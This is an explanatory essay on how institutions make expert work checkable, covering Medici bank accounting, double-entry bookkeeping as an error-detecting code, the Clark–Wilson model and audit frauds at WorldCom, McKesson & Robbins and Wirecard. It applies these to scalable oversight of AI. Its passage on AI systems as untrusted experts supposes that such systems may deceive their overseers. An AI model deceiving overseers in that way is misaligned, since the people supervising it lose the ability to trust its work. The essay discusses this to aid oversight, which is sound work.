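# How human institutions make expert work checkable, and what carries over to overseeing AI

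## The problem of checking someone who knows more than you do

People who rely on experts often cannot judge their work. A patient cannot read a scan, and a company's owner may not know how its engineers arrive at their figures. Over several centuries, merchants, auditors, engineers, laboratories and journals have dealt with this by making experts put their work into forms that an outsider can test, such as balanced ledgers, standard drawings and dated notebooks. Historians of accounting and of science have long studied these methods. AI safety researchers have recently taken up the same problem, because AI systems now do expert work for people who could not do it themselves.

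The Medici Bank of Florence (1397–1494) faced this problem early. In the 1450s the family held most of the capital in branches as far away as Bruges and London, and it dealt with them mainly by letter. *A Modern Look At The Banco De' Medici* (Fazzini, Fici and colleagues, 2016), which draws on the Florentine archives, reports that each branch was a separate company with its own books. Once a year the branch's director settled the accounts and sent Florence a copy of the balance sheet and profit and loss account. The partnership agreements gave the Medici authority over the branches, but the family seldom inspected them. Fazzini and colleagues count this among the causes of several bankruptcies, especially that of the Bruges branch.

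Florence, then, had mostly a sheet of figures that the manager himself had drawn up. Lionetto de' Rossi, who managed the branch at Lyon in the bank's later years, was far too optimistic about how many of his loans would go bad. He also borrowed from other banks, and so reported profits that the branch had not earned. A very good manager would have reported high profits too. Francesco Sassetti, the general manager in Florence, discovered the fraud only when the branch was close to failing.

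Sassetti had at least run a branch himself. Lorenzo de' Medici, who took over the bank in 1469, had little aptitude for business. When Angelo Tani, an experienced partner, asked him to overrule Sassetti and restrict the London branch's lending, Lorenzo answered that he "did not understand such matters". Two experts disagreed, and he could not judge for himself which was right. He later said he had approved the schemes of Tommaso Portinari, the manager at Bruges, because of the same ignorance. The Bruges branch closed in 1478. Its losses and London's together came to more than 70,000 florins, compared with the whole group's capital of about 88,000 florins in the early 1450s.

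The Medici relied on incentives where they did not inspect. At Lyon in 1466 they put up about 66% of the capital but took only 40% of the earnings, and left the rest to Sassetti and two other partners. A share of the profits gives a manager a reason to earn more, but also a reason to overstate the profits if he calculates them himself.

An overseer in Lorenzo's position cannot do the work or judge the result by looking at it. The manager may be honestly mistaken or lying, and the yearly balance sheet can look the same either way. An untrusted expert here means any person or system that knows more than its overseer and may err or deceive.

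### Checkability and the generator–verifier gap

A piece of work is checkable if someone who could not have done it can test whether it is right without spending too much time or money. The definition includes that limit because a check can be possible but impractical. The Medici bank's head office in Florence could always send someone to look at a branch's books, but when it sent Tani to audit the London branch and put it in order in 1467, he did not finish until the spring of 1469. Few owners can spare a senior partner for that long over one set of accounts.

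Some work is checkable as it stands. Take the equation x³ + 2x² = 5,491. Solving it needs a method, or patience, but anyone who hears that the answer is 17 can cube 17 to get 4,913, add twice its square, which is 578, and see that the total is right. The checker need not know how the solver found the number, and need not trust the solver at all. (The substitution leaves open whether 17 is the only solution. That is a separate claim and takes a separate argument.)

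The generator–verifier gap is the difference in difficulty between producing a piece of work and judging it. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of language models, distinguishes a factual version of the gap from a computational one. Human memory shows the factual version when a person who can't recall a name can still pick it out of a list, as people often can. The computational version comes from the theory of P and NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, and NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check that fast. *The Future of Facts* says that for many problems, generating a solution is provably harder than checking it. That is a little too strong for problems in NP, since nobody has proved that P and NP differ, though most computer scientists believe they do.

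A standard example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. Finding one in a large network can be extremely hard, but checking a proposed route only requires following it and ticking off the points. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used this task to test whether a judge must be able to do what it judges. The researchers trained language models to grade answers, basing each grade on the probability the model itself gave the answer. The models learned to recognise valid cycles accurately but still could not produce them, which closely fits the definition of checkability.

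Long chains of reasoning may also be easier to check than to produce. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats such a chain as a path of deductions from a starting point to a conclusion. Whoever builds the path has to find a sequence that holds together, while the checker only has to see whether each step follows. This argument is more an intuition than a proof, and it covers only validity, since a chain in which every step follows can still start from a false premise.

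Checking an answer can also be as hard as producing one, or harder. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes both cases. If a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can produce it can check somebody else's answer by comparing the two, so checking is never much harder than producing. If there are many right answers, a mismatch no longer shows that the other answer is wrong, and producing an answer gets easier because any right one will do. The paper's example uses graphs, which are networks of points and lines. It is easy to draw two graphs with different structures by giving one of them an extra line. But if somebody else has drawn two large graphs, it can be very hard to decide whether they really differ or are the same graph with the points moved about.

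Much professional work has many acceptable answers. Two engineers can design different bridges for the same river, both of them sound, so a difference between the designs doesn't show that either is wrong. Audit opinions, diagnoses and research findings are also hard to check because the facts that would confirm or refute them lie outside the text. You can test a solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but a false statement that "these accounts give a fair picture of the company" reads exactly like a true one. To check it, someone has to examine the company's warehouse and bank statements, just as checking a diagnosis means examining the patient.

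Someone who knows less than an expert can check the expert's work only when the expert also hands over a record that others can inspect. The auditor lists the invoices examined, the doctor keeps the scan, and the researcher supplies the data and calculations. A clerk who could never form an audit opinion can compare an invoice with a ledger entry. But this comparison shows only whether the amounts match. The clerk still doesn't know whether the auditor chose the right invoices or drew the right conclusion from them.

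### Three questions to ask of a record

A record has internal consistency if it agrees with itself, correspondence if it agrees with the world, and method validity if the method behind it works. It can have any one of these properties without the others.

Internal consistency is the easiest thing to test, because the checker needs only the record. The Medici bank kept its books by double entry, which records every transaction twice so that the totals must agree. *Coming of age of double entry* (Lee, 1977) found the system already in use in the 1299–1300 ledger of a Florentine firm's branch in Provence. The Medici balance sheet for the Florence headquarters in 1427, reproduced by Fazzini and colleagues, fails the test, with assets of 100,047 florins against liabilities and capital of 97,493. The bank was doing very well at the time, and Fazzini and colleagues suspect that the bookkeepers did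 not follow the rules of double entry properly, which would make the gap a sign of clumsiness rather than evidence of theft.

The Lyon branch's balance sheet for 1467 comes much closer to balancing. Its two sides differ by some 60 scudi, the local currency, in a total of 108,050. But the branch's deposits included 5,000 scudi under the name of Amédée de Pesmes that actually belonged to Sassetti, as he noted in his own secret book. Nobody could have found this by adding up the columns, because the false name did not change the total. The balance sheet lacked correspondence, the agreement of a record with the facts it describes. Detecting that kind of failure takes evidence from outside the record, in this case Sassetti's secret book.

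Method validity is whether the expert's method gives right answers at a known rate of error, which is separate from how well the expert has documented its use. Beside each debt on the Lyon sheet, a clerk noted when and on what terms the bank expected to be paid, remarking in one case that the debtor "will pay sooner or later". The branch had set aside 719 scudi for bad debts and unpaid salaries together, while nobles and prelates alone owed it more than 18,000. These entries may all have been accurate, but whether the reserve was large enough depended on how well the branch could guess which noblemen would repay. The only way to find that out is to compare many past guesses with what the debtors later did.

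A horoscope shows the difference between the three answers more clearly. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book on quantification by the historian Theodore Porter, counts astrology among the quantitative arts that people once trusted. Suppose an astrologer draws up a chart to choose the sailing date for a merchant's ship. The chart is internally consistent because the arithmetic is correct, and it corresponds with the sky because the planets were where it puts them. It is still worthless for deciding when the ship should leave, and inspecting it more closely would only confirm that the astrologer drew it carefully. In any field, checks that stop at the paperwork risk approving careful work that is useless, which is part of what the accounting scholar Michael Power meant by "rituals of verification".

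### Porter on distrust and numbers

In *Trust in Numbers: The Pursuit of Objectivity in Science and Public Life* (1995), Theodore Porter argued that experts adopt explicit rules and quantification largely because outsiders distrust them. In the more familiar account, numbers succeeded in the natural sciences, and officials and other professions then copied the scientists. Porter instead traced the pressure to politics and administration. Officials who have neither won an election nor inherited a divine right can be accused of arbitrariness or bias, and basing a decision on a calculation gives them a defence. On his university page, *Theodore Porter*, he describes quantitative objectivity as "the use of rules to confine and tame the personal and subjective". He adds that science did not always treat this mechanical objectivity as an ideal, but came to do so, at least in its rhetoric, as it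 adapted to modern political and administrative life.

One of the book's main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which planned dams and harbours and had to justify them by cost–benefit analysis, which compares a project's costs and benefits in money. The Corps adopted stricter, uniform rules for its calculations as railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its figures. According to Porter, accountants and actuaries often resisted such rules and defended their own discretion.

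Surfing Complexity's *book review trust in numbers* (2024) describes a struggle in which professionals claim private knowledge and ask for trust, until the public eventually refuses and makes them disclose it. Porter, who wrote the book, doubts that people are better off when rules replace judgment, and the reviewer agrees. A discussion at Surfing Complexity links the book to the paper "Transparency is Surveillance", in which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen goes further. He argues that experts who must justify each decision to non-experts will tend to make decisions that non-experts can follow, so the demand for reasons changes the work as well as exposing it.

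The Medici partnership articles forbade Portinari to lend more than 6,000 pounds groat, the Flemish money of account, yet by Lorenzo's reckoning Charles the Bold, Duke of Burgundy, alone came to owe the branch 16,150. An owner who doesn't understand lending can still check a limit like this by comparing two numbers. In London, though, the branch could hardly export English wool without lending to King Edward IV, and Florence's weavers depended on that wool. A flat ban on loans to princes would have been just as easy to check, but it would have endangered the trade the branch was there to carry on. There was a real case for leaving the decision to the local manager, and the bank did so, but it lost 51,533 florins in London.

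Porter's thesis is about why experts submit to rules, and it does not settle whether the rules improve the work. Distrust can also be fair to the expert, as with Rossi, whose estimate of his bad loans was also a professional judgment.

### AI systems as untrusted experts

In AI safety, scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising an AI system that has more expertise than its supervisors. In *Supervising unreliable experts*, yondonfu observes that organisations have long faced the same problem with human staff, and have handled it with reporting lines, peer review, retrospectives and red teams (colleagues whose job is to attack a plan). The comparison holds up fairly well, but AI systems now produce code, proofs and analyses faster than any staff of experts could redo them, so an overseer who checks by repeating the work can repeat only a small part of it. yondonfu attributes experts'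 unreliability to honest mistakes, but an overseer of human or AI experts also has to allow for deception. According to the essay, supervisors gain a working knowledge of the field from the reviews they sit through, and those who get too far from the work start making bad decisions. People who see only a small part of an AI system's output will gain less of that knowledge, while the tasks they delegate are getting harder.

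## Double-entry bookkeeping: two records that must agree

In double-entry bookkeeping, a firm records every transaction twice, as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another. Debits increase what the firm owns or has spent, and credits increase what it owes, has earned or has received from its owners. *Banking and Bookkeeping* (Anderson, 2020), a chapter of a computer security textbook, gives the example of a firm that sells $100 of goods on credit. The bookkeeper credits the Sales account with $100 and debits Receivables, the account for money that customers owe. When the customer pays, the bookkeeper credits Receivables with $100, which cancels the debt, and debits Cash. That leaves a credit of $100 in Sales, a debit of $100 in Cash and nothing in Receivables.

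To draw up a trial balance, the bookkeeper lists the balance of every account and adds up the debits and the credits separately. The two totals should agree, because every entry added the same amount to both sides. If a clerk entered the customer's $100 payment correctly in Receivables but as $10 in Cash, the debits would total $90 less than the credits. Anyone who can add could see that something was wrong, without knowing the trade or having seen the goods.

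### Bookkeeping as an error-detecting code

A failed trial balance means there is a mistake somewhere, but the bookkeeper still has to find it. Arya, Fellingham and colleagues (1996), in *Double Entry Bookkeeping and Error Correction*, showed that a checker can often find the mistake by comparing the balances with the list of transactions behind them. Their method comes from coding theory, which engineers use to add redundant digits to a message so that the receiver can detect and repair transmission errors.

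Their example is a firm with four transactions. It sells shares for 100, buys equipment for 80, receives 30 in cash from customers, and records 20 of depreciation, the equipment's loss of value through use. The amounts form the vector t = [100 80 30 20]. The generator matrix, G, has a row for each transaction and a column for each account. A 1 means the transaction raises the account's balance, and a −1 means the transaction lowers it.

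| Transaction | Cash | Equipment | Accumulated depreciation | Capital stock | Sales | Depreciation expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sell shares (100) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Buy equipment (80) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Cash sales (30) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Depreciation (20) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Balance (t · G)** | **50** | **80** | **20** | **100** | **30** | **20** |

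Multiplying t by G gives the balances in the bottom row. Cash, for instance, is 100 − 80 + 30 = 50. The debit balances (cash, equipment and depreciation expense) total 150, and so do the three credit balances.

An auditor who receives the four transactions and the six balances can check whether they agree by using the parity-check matrix, H = [−Gᵀ | I]. The left block is G with its rows and columns swapped and its signs reversed. The right block is an identity matrix, which has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

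| Row of H | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ | t₄ | Cash | Equip. | Acc. dep. | Stock | Sales | Dep. exp. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accumulated depreciation | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capital stock | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sales | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
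| Depreciation expense | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row of H takes the stated balance of one account and subtracts the balance that the transactions imply. Multiplying H by the ten numbers gives six differences, which coding theorists call the syndrome. If the books are consistent, all six are zero.

If the clerk writes 92 for equipment instead of 80, the trial balance is out by 12, but that could mean a debit account is 12 too high or a credit account is 12 too low. The syndrome is [0 12 0 0 0 0], because the equipment row gives 92 − 80 = 12 and every other row gives zero. This is 12 times the Equipment column of H and is not a multiple of any other column. If there is only one error, it must be in equipment, and subtracting 12 from 92 gives the correct 80.

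The method also detects pairs of errors that cancel out. If the clerk writes 40 for cash and 90 for equipment, the debits still come to 150 and the trial balance agrees. The syndrome is [−10 10 0 0 0 0], which shows an error but has two possible explanations. Either both balances are wrong, or both are right and the clerk listed the equipment purchase as 80 when it was really 90. An auditor who assumed a single error would change the purchase to 90. If the balances were actually wrong, all ten numbers would then agree, but three of them would be false. Someone has to check the seller's invoice to tell which explanation is right.

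Arya and colleagues prove that the method can locate any single error and detect any two, as long as no two transactions affect the same pair of accounts in the same proportions. This condition fails in their larger example, which has twelve transactions and seven accounts, because the firm has one account for all its shareholders' equity. Overstating cash sales by $200 therefore produces the same syndrome as overstating a sale of shares by $200 or understating a dividend by $200. Giving share capital and dividends their own accounts removes the ambiguity, so a firm that keeps more detailed accounts can find more of its own mistakes.

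Three errors can pass unnoticed if they match. If the owner of the small firm changes its sales from 30 to 40 in the list of transactions and also adds 10 to both Sales and Cash, every row of H still gives zero. The same happens if the bookkeeper lists a sale that never took place and enters it in both accounts. If a cashier pockets a customer's money and records nothing, neither account changes, so the books don't show the theft. And if the bookkeeper treats a repair bill as a purchase of equipment from the start, the firm looks richer than it is, but the debits still equal the credits. In all these cases the record is internally consistent but doesn't correspond to what happened.

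### Different clerks, different books

The arithmetic gives little protection against a bookkeeper who controls all the accounts, since making two matching false entries is hardly more work than making one. Anderson explains that in all but the smallest firms, different clerks kept different books. A clerk who wanted to cancel a friend's debt in Receivables needed a matching debit in a book another clerk kept. Most frauds therefore took at least two people, and each had to trust the other to keep quiet.

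Banks also made physical checks. Every evening the cashiers counted their banknotes and compared them with the cash ledger before locking them in the vault. Inspectors could also arrive at a branch unannounced and require the staff to balance all the books before going home. Counting the money tests whether the ledger matches the cash, but it does not reveal a sale if the employee keeps the money and never records it. James Ritty, a saloon owner in Dayton, Ohio, whose employees stole from him, patented a cash register with a bell and a paper tape in 1879.

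Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no single person can both commit and conceal a falsehood. Anderson distinguishes two forms. Under dual control, two people must approve the same action, as when a bank requires two managers to sign a guarantee for another bank's loan. Under functional separation, people do different parts of the job. When a company buys something, for example, a manager decides on the purchase, a purchasing clerk places the order and a storekeeper records the delivery. An accounts clerk then compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record before preparing the cheque. Anderson often prefers functional separation because it divides know-how as well as access.

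### Control or persuasion?

Anderson says double entry evolved to control fraud once firms had grown too large for the owner's family to supervise. Historians disagree about whether this is why merchants adopted it. Basu and Waymire's *The Evolution of Double-Entry Bookkeeping* (2023) dates its earliest known use to a Florentine bank in 1211 and cites research suggesting that banks wanted loan records that were easier to audit. With double entry, a banker could follow a loan and its repayments in one account or through cross-references between accounts, and Italian courts came to accept such records as evidence. This supports the view that double entry was adopted for control, though the evidence concerns disputes with borrowers more than theft by clerks.

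The sociologists Bruce Carruthers and Wendy Espeland argued in 1991 that double entry spread largely because orderly, balanced books helped merchants convince other people that their business was rational and legitimate. Some of the history that Basu and Waymire review fits this well. Early manuals recommended double entry partly because it helped a merchant keep a reputation for honesty and so borrow more easily. The steelmaker Andrew Carnegie adopted it because "all the great firms kept their books in double entry". Commonplace's *Bookkeeping as Ideology* reports that double entry was more popular than ever before in nineteenth-century America, and that schools were teaching it by the 1830s. The essay links this to the promise of certainty in an unstable commercial economy.

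The historian Basil Yamey doubted that double entry had any clear advantage over single entry, in which a bookkeeper records each change in cash or stock separately. Large organisations had long prospered with single entry. Yamey thought double entry had become established because schools taught it and gradually stopped teaching single entry. Basu and Waymire argue that it survived because it measured profit sooner and more precisely, so firms using it made better decisions, even if their owners never knew why. The difficulty for this theory is that firms seldom drew up complete income statements before 1800, almost six centuries after the Florentine bank. Basu and Waymire offer it as a hypothesis for others to test.

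Control and persuasion are hard to separate in this evidence. A ledger persuades a judge or lender partly because it would be hard to falsify, which depends on who kept it and whether anyone checked it. But balanced books can also impress people who don't know how many clerks kept them. The Medici bank flourished in 1427 although its headquarters' balance sheet did not balance, which suggests that at least one very successful firm did not depend on strict balancing for control. Merchants probably adopted double entry for different reasons in different places, and its spread is weak evidence of how much fraud it prevented.

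### The Clark–Wilson model

When firms moved their books to computers, they had to specify which changes the software would allow. The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's standard for secure computers, was mainly about stopping people from reading secrets. In 1987 the computer scientist David Clark and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, argued that businesses worry more about people changing records improperly. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reprints Clark and Wilson's paper along with the findings of a workshop that examined it.

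In the Clark–Wilson model, users can change protected records only by running approved programs, called transformation procedures. Each procedure must take the records from one valid state to another. In bookkeeping, for example, a program that posts a debit must also post an equal credit. A separate integrity verification procedure tests whether the records are valid at a given moment, much as an accountant checks that the books balance.

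The argument that the records stay valid is a proof by induction. Suppose the verification procedure finds the records valid on Monday morning. The first program to run afterwards leaves them valid, so the next one also starts from valid records, and so on. The proof requires that only the approved programs can change the records, and that each program finishes before another uses the same data.

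The computer must also identify its users, keep a list of who may run which program on which records, and write every change to a log that nobody can alter. It can enforce the list, but people have to decide whether the list separates duties properly and inspect the programs. Clark and Wilson's most basic rule is that whoever writes or approves a program may not run it on live records.

None of this ensures that an entry is true. Clark and Wilson describe an employee who can order goods, record their arrival and authorise payment. That employee can pay a fictitious company for goods that never come, and the books will still balance even though they list stock that doesn't exist. Anderson points out that the model also wouldn't stop someone from paying cash into the wrong bank account. The model relies on separation of duties to keep the records accurate, and assumes that the people involved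 do not collude.

After the workshop, Clark and Wilson wrote that the periodic check should also compare the records with the world, for example by counting inventory. They conceded that this was hard to express in a formal model of a computer system. The comparison is even harder for forecasts, such as Lionetto de' Rossi's estimate of his bad loans at Lyon, because nobody can check them until the period they cover has passed.

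Katzke and Ruthberg report that the workshop's members thought it a weak separation to have two people do exactly the same thing, such as entering the same figures. This catches typing errors, but two people working from the same false invoice will enter the same false number, just as several AI models may share an error. The members preferred two people who reach the result by different routes, ideally with conflicting motives. For instance, a storekeeper who has to answer for missing stock has a reason not to sign for goods that never arrived.

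### When one computer holds every ledger

In a modern system, a single program usually posts both sides of an entry. This saves the clerk from writing everything twice, but it also makes agreement between the two sides weaker evidence than it was when two clerks wrote them independently. Anderson warns that the ledgers may be separate only in the user interface. If they are all views of one database, a technician with access to the machine and an editing tool may be able to change both sides of an entry at once.

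The essay *Double-entry bookkeeping* concludes that computerisation usually removes the security advantage double entry once had. To restore it, a firm would have to keep its ledgers in separate trust domains, for instance on different computers run by different people. A multinational might do this anyway, but for most firms it would be much more work than buying an accounting package.

That conclusion is slightly too strong for banks, where Anderson describes a partial substitute. Different teams write different parts of the system, an internal auditor and a test department examine the code, and the machine that runs it has no programming tools. A programmer who wants a larger balance has to take the money from another account, because otherwise the ledgers no longer add up to zero, which sets off an alarm. This works only against people who can't reach the whole system. Anderson estimates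 that a real bank has to trust thirty or forty people, including its top system administrators.

An administrator could also invent two users and have them jointly approve a large payment. Clark and Wilson saw this problem, which arises because a computer cannot tell by itself whether two accounts belong to the same person. Outsiders can exploit it too, because taking over two clerks' computers is easier than corrupting two clerks, especially when both machines have the same software and security holes.

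People may also trust the computer's total too much. The UK Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon to monitor the shopkeepers who ran most of its branches. Bugs in Horizon produced debts that the shopkeepers did not owe. Some went bankrupt, and courts jailed several for frauds they had not committed. 587 of them sued, and in December 2019 they won an apology and £58 million. The judge found that Horizon "was not remotely robust". Anderson writes that much of their legal effort went into forcing the Post Office to let their experts examine the software. Many legal systems presume that an accounting system works unless someone produces evidence that it does not, and such evidence is difficult to produce without access to the system.

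### WorldCom: false entries in balanced books

The American telephone company WorldCom committed one of the largest accounting frauds in history between 1999 and 2002. In *Report of Investigation*, written for the company's board, Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003) traced $9.25 billion in improper entries. About $7.3 billion of this involved line costs, the fees WorldCom paid to carry calls and data over other companies' networks. These costs usually exceeded 50% of revenue, but the company wanted to report about 42%.

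In 1999 and 2000, WorldCom drew on money it had set aside for expected bills to cut its reported line costs by about $3.3 billion, often without analyzing whether it still needed the money. When those reserves ran low, the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, had staff move $3.5 billion of line costs out of expenses and into asset accounts, as if the company had bought equipment. For the second quarter of 2001, they moved $560 million, which turned a $401 million loss into a reported $159 million profit.

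An entry for an invented event can debit an asset account and credit an expense account by the same amount, so the trial balance still agrees. The parity-check matrix would not reveal the entry either, because the list of transactions matches both accounts.

WorldCom also had different people keeping different records. The General Accounting group in Mississippi made the entries, while the Property Accounting group in Texas kept the database of the company's assets and had to adjust it by hand because the transfers had bypassed the normal procedure for capital spending. Beresford and colleagues found that employees in several groups knew or suspected that the accounting was wrong. Some complained to their supervisors and a few refused to make entries, but most went along because they feared for their jobs. The fraud required many people to cooperate, as Anderson's explanation implies, and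 they did so because they took orders from the same senior managers.

According to a case study from Auburn University, WorldCom's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had attested that the company's procedures for line-cost reserves and for recording assets were effective. The bankruptcy court's examiner, Thornburgh (2003), told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that there had been "a broad breakdown of the system of internal controls". The accounting staff routinely entered round sums of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars after a quarter had ended, with no supporting documents. Asking for the paperwork behind a few of those entries would have revealed more than any trial balance could.

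WorldCom's internal auditors eventually did that, though managers obstructed them. In July 2001, when they began reviewing line costs, the controller, David Myers, had the accounting system's security officer deny them access to the area that held head office's adjustments. In spring 2002 they began examining capital spending, and they persisted even though Sullivan, to whom they partly reported, discouraged them. Myers finally admitted that he could not support the transfers. The board dismissed Sullivan, and on June 25, 2002 WorldCom announced that it would restate its accounts. It filed for bankruptcy less than a month later.

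## Audit trails: following a claim back to its source

WorldCom's internal auditors exposed the company's fraud by asking for the documents behind its accounting entries. An audit trail is the chain of records that links a reported result to the events and documents behind it. Accountants can follow it in either direction.

Suppose a furniture maker reports sales of $2 million for the year. To check that those sales took place, an auditor picks an entry from the sales ledger, say $4,200 on March 14, and asks for the document that supports it. The bookkeeper produces invoice 1873, for 60 chairs at $70 each. The firm should also have the customer's order and a delivery note that the customer signed when the chairs arrived. Auditors call this kind of check vouching. If nobody can find an invoice or a delivery note, the firm may have invented the sale.

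Tracing starts from the document. The auditor takes the delivery note for the 60 chairs from the loading dock, finds invoice 1873, then looks for the $4,200 in the ledger and in the year's total. If the chairs left the building but the ledger has no entry for them, the firm has omitted a sale.

An auditor who starts from ledger entries will miss sales left out of the ledger, and one who starts from delivery notes will miss ledger entries that have no delivery note. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, distinguishes existence or occurrence (the recorded item is real) from completeness (the accounts leave nothing out). A company that wants to look richer than it is will tend to invent sales and omit debts, so a suspicious auditor checks recorded sales against source documents (vouching)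 and follows suppliers' bills into the ledger (tracing). Neither method catches a sale that nobody recorded anywhere, because the auditor has no entry or document to start from.

### Who controls the evidence

How much a document proves depends largely on who could have altered or invented it. The furniture maker printed invoice 1873 itself, and could have printed one for chairs that never existed. The table ranks, from weakest to strongest, the evidence an auditor might have that the firm owns 500 unsold chairs.

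| Kind of evidence | Example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's own statement | The warehouse manager says there are 500 chairs | The company |
| Internal document | The stock ledger shows 500 chairs | The company |
| Outsider's document | A supplier's invoice for 500 chairs, from the company's files | The supplier wrote it, but the company has had it since |
| Direct confirmation | An independent warehouse writes to the auditor that it is holding 500 chairs | The warehouse |
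| Physical inspection | The auditor counts the chairs | The auditor |

*AS 1105* has general rules rather than this five-step scale, but they rank evidence in a similar order. Evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is usually more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else. Questioning the company's staff never provides enough evidence by itself.

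Counting the chairs shows that they are there, but not that the company owns them or could sell them. Nobody can physically count a debt, so the best evidence of what customers owe is usually a reply from the customers.

Documents from outsiders are awkward evidence because they often reach the auditor through the company. PCAOB (2025) describes a new duty for electronic versions of these documents, which applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. Auditors must find out where the company got each document and how the company handled it, and must test either the document for changes or the company's controls over it. But *AS 1105* says that auditors are not expected to be experts in spotting forgeries, and that collecting more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality.

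### McKesson & Robbins

The American drug company McKesson & Robbins reported assets of more than $87 million at the end of 1937, about $19 million of which did not exist. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, held hearings after the fraud came to light in December 1938. Its summary, reprinted in SEC (1968), names the company's president, F. Donald Coster, as the organiser. Coster was really Philip Musica, who already had convictions for commercial fraud. Two of his brothers worked for the company under false names, one as assistant treasurer and the other as head of shipping, receiving and warehousing. A third brother ran the dummy firms with which McKesson supposedly traded.

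On paper, McKesson bought crude drugs from five Canadian suppliers, left them in the suppliers' warehouses, and sold them abroad through an agent. A Montreal banking firm, Manning & Company, supposedly handled the payments. All these firms were fictitious or fronts, and the conspirators printed stationery for them and produced matching invoices, shipping notices and bank statements. In the earlier years they also moved real money. McKesson paid out $24.8 million on the false trade, and about $21.9 million came back disguised as customers' payments or transfers from Manning.

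McKesson's auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., followed this trail with some care. According to the profession's own summary of the testimony, a letter to members from the American Institute of Accountants (1939), they compared customers' balances with invoices and shipping notices, and checked that payments came in after the year's end. They also received letters from the five suppliers, mailed directly to the auditors' offices, confirming how much stock each was holding for McKesson. The letters appear to have been forgeries. Direct confirmation ranks high as evidence because it comes from an outsider, but here it came from the president's brother.

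The auditors did not write to the customers. They had raised the idea with the president, who asked them not to, and they thought it unnecessary because the accounts were in excellent condition. The foreign customers were real companies that had never done this kind of business with McKesson, so their replies could have exposed the fraud. Before 1935, the company claimed to keep the drugs at its own plant in Connecticut, but the auditors did not go to look for them. They relied on stock lists signed by employees.

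Price, Waterhouse argued that no practical system could withstand a conspiracy led by a company's chief executive, and that such cases were too rare to justify the extra work of guarding against them. The SEC said that checking every transaction, which some people thought was the only way to reveal the fraud, would "merely have covered a larger volume of the same kinds of fictitious" documents. The auditors had spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit, about 97% of them on parts of the company where the fraud did not take place. The SEC thought that inspecting the stock and writing to the customers should have revealed the overstatement. It also blamed the auditors for not being vigilant, since they had worked for Coster's companies for 14 years and passed over many odd details.

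The profession changed its rules within a year. The October 1939 text, in the American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948), made it normal practice, "wherever practicable and reasonable", for auditors to attend the counting of stock and to confirm significant debts by writing to the debtors. If an outside custodian held a large part of the stock, auditors could no longer rely on the custodian's letter without further inquiries. This rule would have covered the five Canadian suppliers. The Institute still maintained that the old methods had nearly always worked, and it warned that the new ones would cost businesses more.

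American auditors have had to confirm receivables, with some exceptions, ever since. The McKesson case is good evidence that a letter to the right person can expose a fraud that auditors missed in thousands of hours with the books. It is much harder to know how many frauds the rule has deterred, because we can't count the frauds that managers decided not to attempt.

### Wirecard

Eighty years later the German payments company Wirecard collapsed over cash that nobody could find. Partner firms in Asia supposedly processed much of its business, and a trustee supposedly held the money in bank accounts. The accounting firm EY approved Wirecard's accounts for 2016 to 2018. A special investigator later examined those audits for members of the German parliament. According to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*, the investigator found that EY appeared to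 have checked the Asian revenue only indirectly, through confirmations from the partners and the trustee. Inconsistencies in those documents could have alerted EY.

EY became suspicious in early 2020, when it learned that the trust accounts had moved from Singapore to the Philippines. The National reports that EY then asked Wirecard to prove the accounts were real by transferring €440 million in four instalments. A transfer is harder to fake than a bank statement because the money has to exist. Even so, a company might borrow the money for a few days, and McKesson's money had gone round in a circle for years. Wirecard kept putting the payments off. EY already had statements from the banks declaring that the accounts existed, but when it interviewed the banks' senior managers, they admitted that the statements were spurious.

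Wirecard was missing €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet. DW's *Wirecard committed 'elaborate fraud' say auditors* reports that the money was supposed to be at two Philippine banks, but the country's central bank said it had never entered the financial system there. Wirecard filed for bankruptcy in June 2020. EY did ask the banks that year, after it had approved three years of accounts, so a PCAOB official's speech, *Collecting Better Evidence*, is too sweeping when it says that "no one asked the banks".

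A conversation with senior managers was enough to discredit the statements in this case, though EY said that even the most robust audit might not uncover a fraud of this kind. EY has a point about confirmations in general, since fraudsters sometimes bribe or coerce an employee of a real bank into confirming a false balance on the bank's own letterhead (Fortune, 2020). The German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new public-interest clients for two years, according to Compliance Week's *EY Germany receives two-year ban over Wirecard audit work*. The regulator considered the audits negligent, in some cases grossly, but did not establish criminal intent (The Irish Times, 2024).

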